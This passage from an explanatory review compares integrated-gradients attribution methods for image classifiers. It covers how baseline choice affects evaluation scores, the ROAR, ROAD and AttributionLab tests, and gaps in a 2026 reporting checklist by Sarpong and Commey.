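| Method | Zero | Mean colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

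Each method does best with a different baseline. For ordinary IG, blur nearly doubles the score over zero, while for Spectral IG blur is the worst of the three. The ranking of the methods also depends on the baseline. Guided IG comes second with zero, first with the mean colour and last with blur. Sarpong and Commey say that a zero baseline is almost always wrong for images and that a blurred or mean image is more appropriate. The table supports this advice for IG and Guided IG but not for Spectral IG.

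Spectral IG leads ordinary IG by 0.189 with a zero baseline, 0.053 with the mean colour and 0.010 with blur. The paper's main comparison starts both methods from zero, where the lead is largest. Kim and colleagues emphasise that their method has the highest average and varies least across the baselines, and their results support this. But they were testing their own method, they give no margins of error for the table, and a lead of 0.010 on 500 photographs could easily be chance.

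They also don't say what replaces the removed pixels in the DiffID test. If the replacement was blur, IG's high score with a blurred baseline may only reflect the match between baseline and replacement. If it was black, IG did best with a baseline that didn't match the replacement, which would be better evidence for the blurred baseline.

### Retraining the model, or filling the gaps differently

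Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", because removing pixels can produce images unlike the training data. The experimenter removes the highest-ranked pixels from the images in the dataset, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. Lower accuracy means the removed pixels held more useful information. The result is compared with that of removing the same share of pixels at random. ROAR still needs a replacement colour, but the new network is trained on images containing that colour and can learn to ignore it.

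Kim and colleagues ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, replacing removed pixels with the mean colour. After they removed half the pixels in the order given by Spectral IG, the retrained network's accuracy was about 30%, lower than for any other method. The experiment doesn't help in choosing a baseline, since ordinary IG and Spectral IG both used a zero baseline.

Retraining also changes what the test measures. Suppose the original network recognises a bird by its beak, but the feet would identify it just as well. A correct map highlights the beak, so the test removes it. The new network then learns to use the feet, and its accuracy hardly falls. The map gets a poor score even though it describes the original network correctly. ROAR also needs a separate round of training for each method and each share of removed pixels, which Sarpong and Commey say has limited it to small experiments.

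The shape of the removed region can still reveal the correct class, as it can when tokens are dropped from a vision transformer. The ROAD test is designed to hide such shapes by filling removed pixels according to a fixed rule with some noise added, without retraining the model. In Kim and colleagues' results for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, Spectral IG and Blur IG ranked first and second on both DiffID and ROAD. SAMP, which uses a blurred image to search for its own path, ranked third of ten on DiffID but eighth on ROAD. The top two rankings therefore don't seem to depend on one way of filling removed pixels, but SAMP's high rank on DiffID might.

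Comparing saliency maps with objects that people have outlined avoids replacement colours, but it doesn't test what the model responds to. The differences between methods can also be much smaller on such tests. On ImageNet with ResNet-18, Spectral IG's DiffID is more than twice that of ordinary IG, but its overlap with the labelled boxes is 0.508, compared with 0.494 for ordinary IG.

### Images whose relevant pixels are known

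Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, avoid the problem by building a network by hand, so that they know which pixels it uses. Designing only the images isn't enough, because a trained network may ignore features it was meant to use. In one trial, a network reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects near the edge of the picture, although the objects in the centre were also meant to determine the answer.

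Their main images contain patches of several colours on a very dark grey background, (20, 20, 20) on the scale from 0 to 255. The network has to name the patch colour that covers the most pixels. For each colour, three small circuits check whether a pixel's red, green and blue values are exactly right, and each returns 1 or 0. The network combines them as

$$C = \mathrm{ReLU}(I_R + I_G + I_B - 2)$$

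which is 1 only if all three values match. Later layers count the matches. Every patch pixel therefore matters equally, and background pixels don't matter.

Zhang and colleagues compared each map with the known relevant pixels, using a version of F1 that accounts for the size of each attribution, and set the pass mark at 0.5. IG and occlusion both failed with a black baseline but passed with the true background colour. Black and (20, 20, 20) are hard to tell apart by eye, so a small error in the baseline can make a method fail, at least for this network.

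This is the clearest evidence that a correct baseline can exist, but the design of the images favours the background colour. That baseline always gives background pixels zero attribution, which is correct here because the images were designed so that the background is irrelevant. If the network's task were to count background pixels, the same baseline would give zero attribution to every pixel that mattered. The result supports using the colour a model treats as absence when that colour is known, which is rare for photographs.

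Zhang and colleagues used the same set-up to evaluate the tests themselves. They built one version of the network that ignores unfamiliar colours and another that reacts to them unpredictably, as trained networks may do. They ranked the attribution methods by their agreement with the known pixels and compared this ranking with those from three tests, using a rank correlation where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The third test, Sensitivity-N, removes sets of pixels and checks whether the change in output matches the sum of their attributions.

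| Network's response to unfamiliar colours | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Reacts unpredictably | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

With the unpredictable network, the insertion ranking was almost unrelated to the true one. This fits the finding by Picard and colleagues that insertion gets most of its score from images unlike the training data, and it's a good reason not to treat insertion's consistency as a sign of accuracy. With the other network, insertion still reached only 0.42. One possible reason is that F1 depends on the size of the attributions, which doesn't affect insertion.

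The effect may be weaker in ordinary classifiers. The hand-built network treats a colour as unfamiliar even if it differs from a known one by a single unit in one channel, while trained networks usually respond to such small changes more gradually. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one, and they didn't study transformers.

### What the 2026 checklist asks authors to report

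Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on a baseline is a failure only if researchers don't state the baseline or present their map as the only correct one. Their checklist, from July 2026, asks authors to report ten things:

1. the model and the exact output they explain, such as a logit or a probability;
2. what counts as a feature, and how they processed the map for display;
3. the baseline, or the collection of reference inputs and the number of samples;
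4. what it means for a feature to be absent;
5. the path and the number of steps, or the sampling method;
6. which formal properties, such as completeness, the method has;
7. the approximation error and any randomness;
8. whether the map changes when they randomise the model's weights or its training labels;
9. at least one measure of accuracy and one of stability;
10. the known problems that could affect the result.

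Under the third checklist item, authors can describe the baseline as "zero", but readers can't tell which colour that is unless the authors also report the input encoding, which the checklist doesn't explicitly list.

The ninth item has a larger gap. It requires a score such as the area under the insertion curve but not the replacement used in the test, even though the paper warns elsewhere that both curves depend on it. The paper's example of a complete report describes IG on a ResNet-50 with a baseline blurred by 30 pixels and gives an insertion score of 0.74, but doesn't say which image the pixels were inserted into. If it was the same blurred copy, the test used the same baseline as the explanation.
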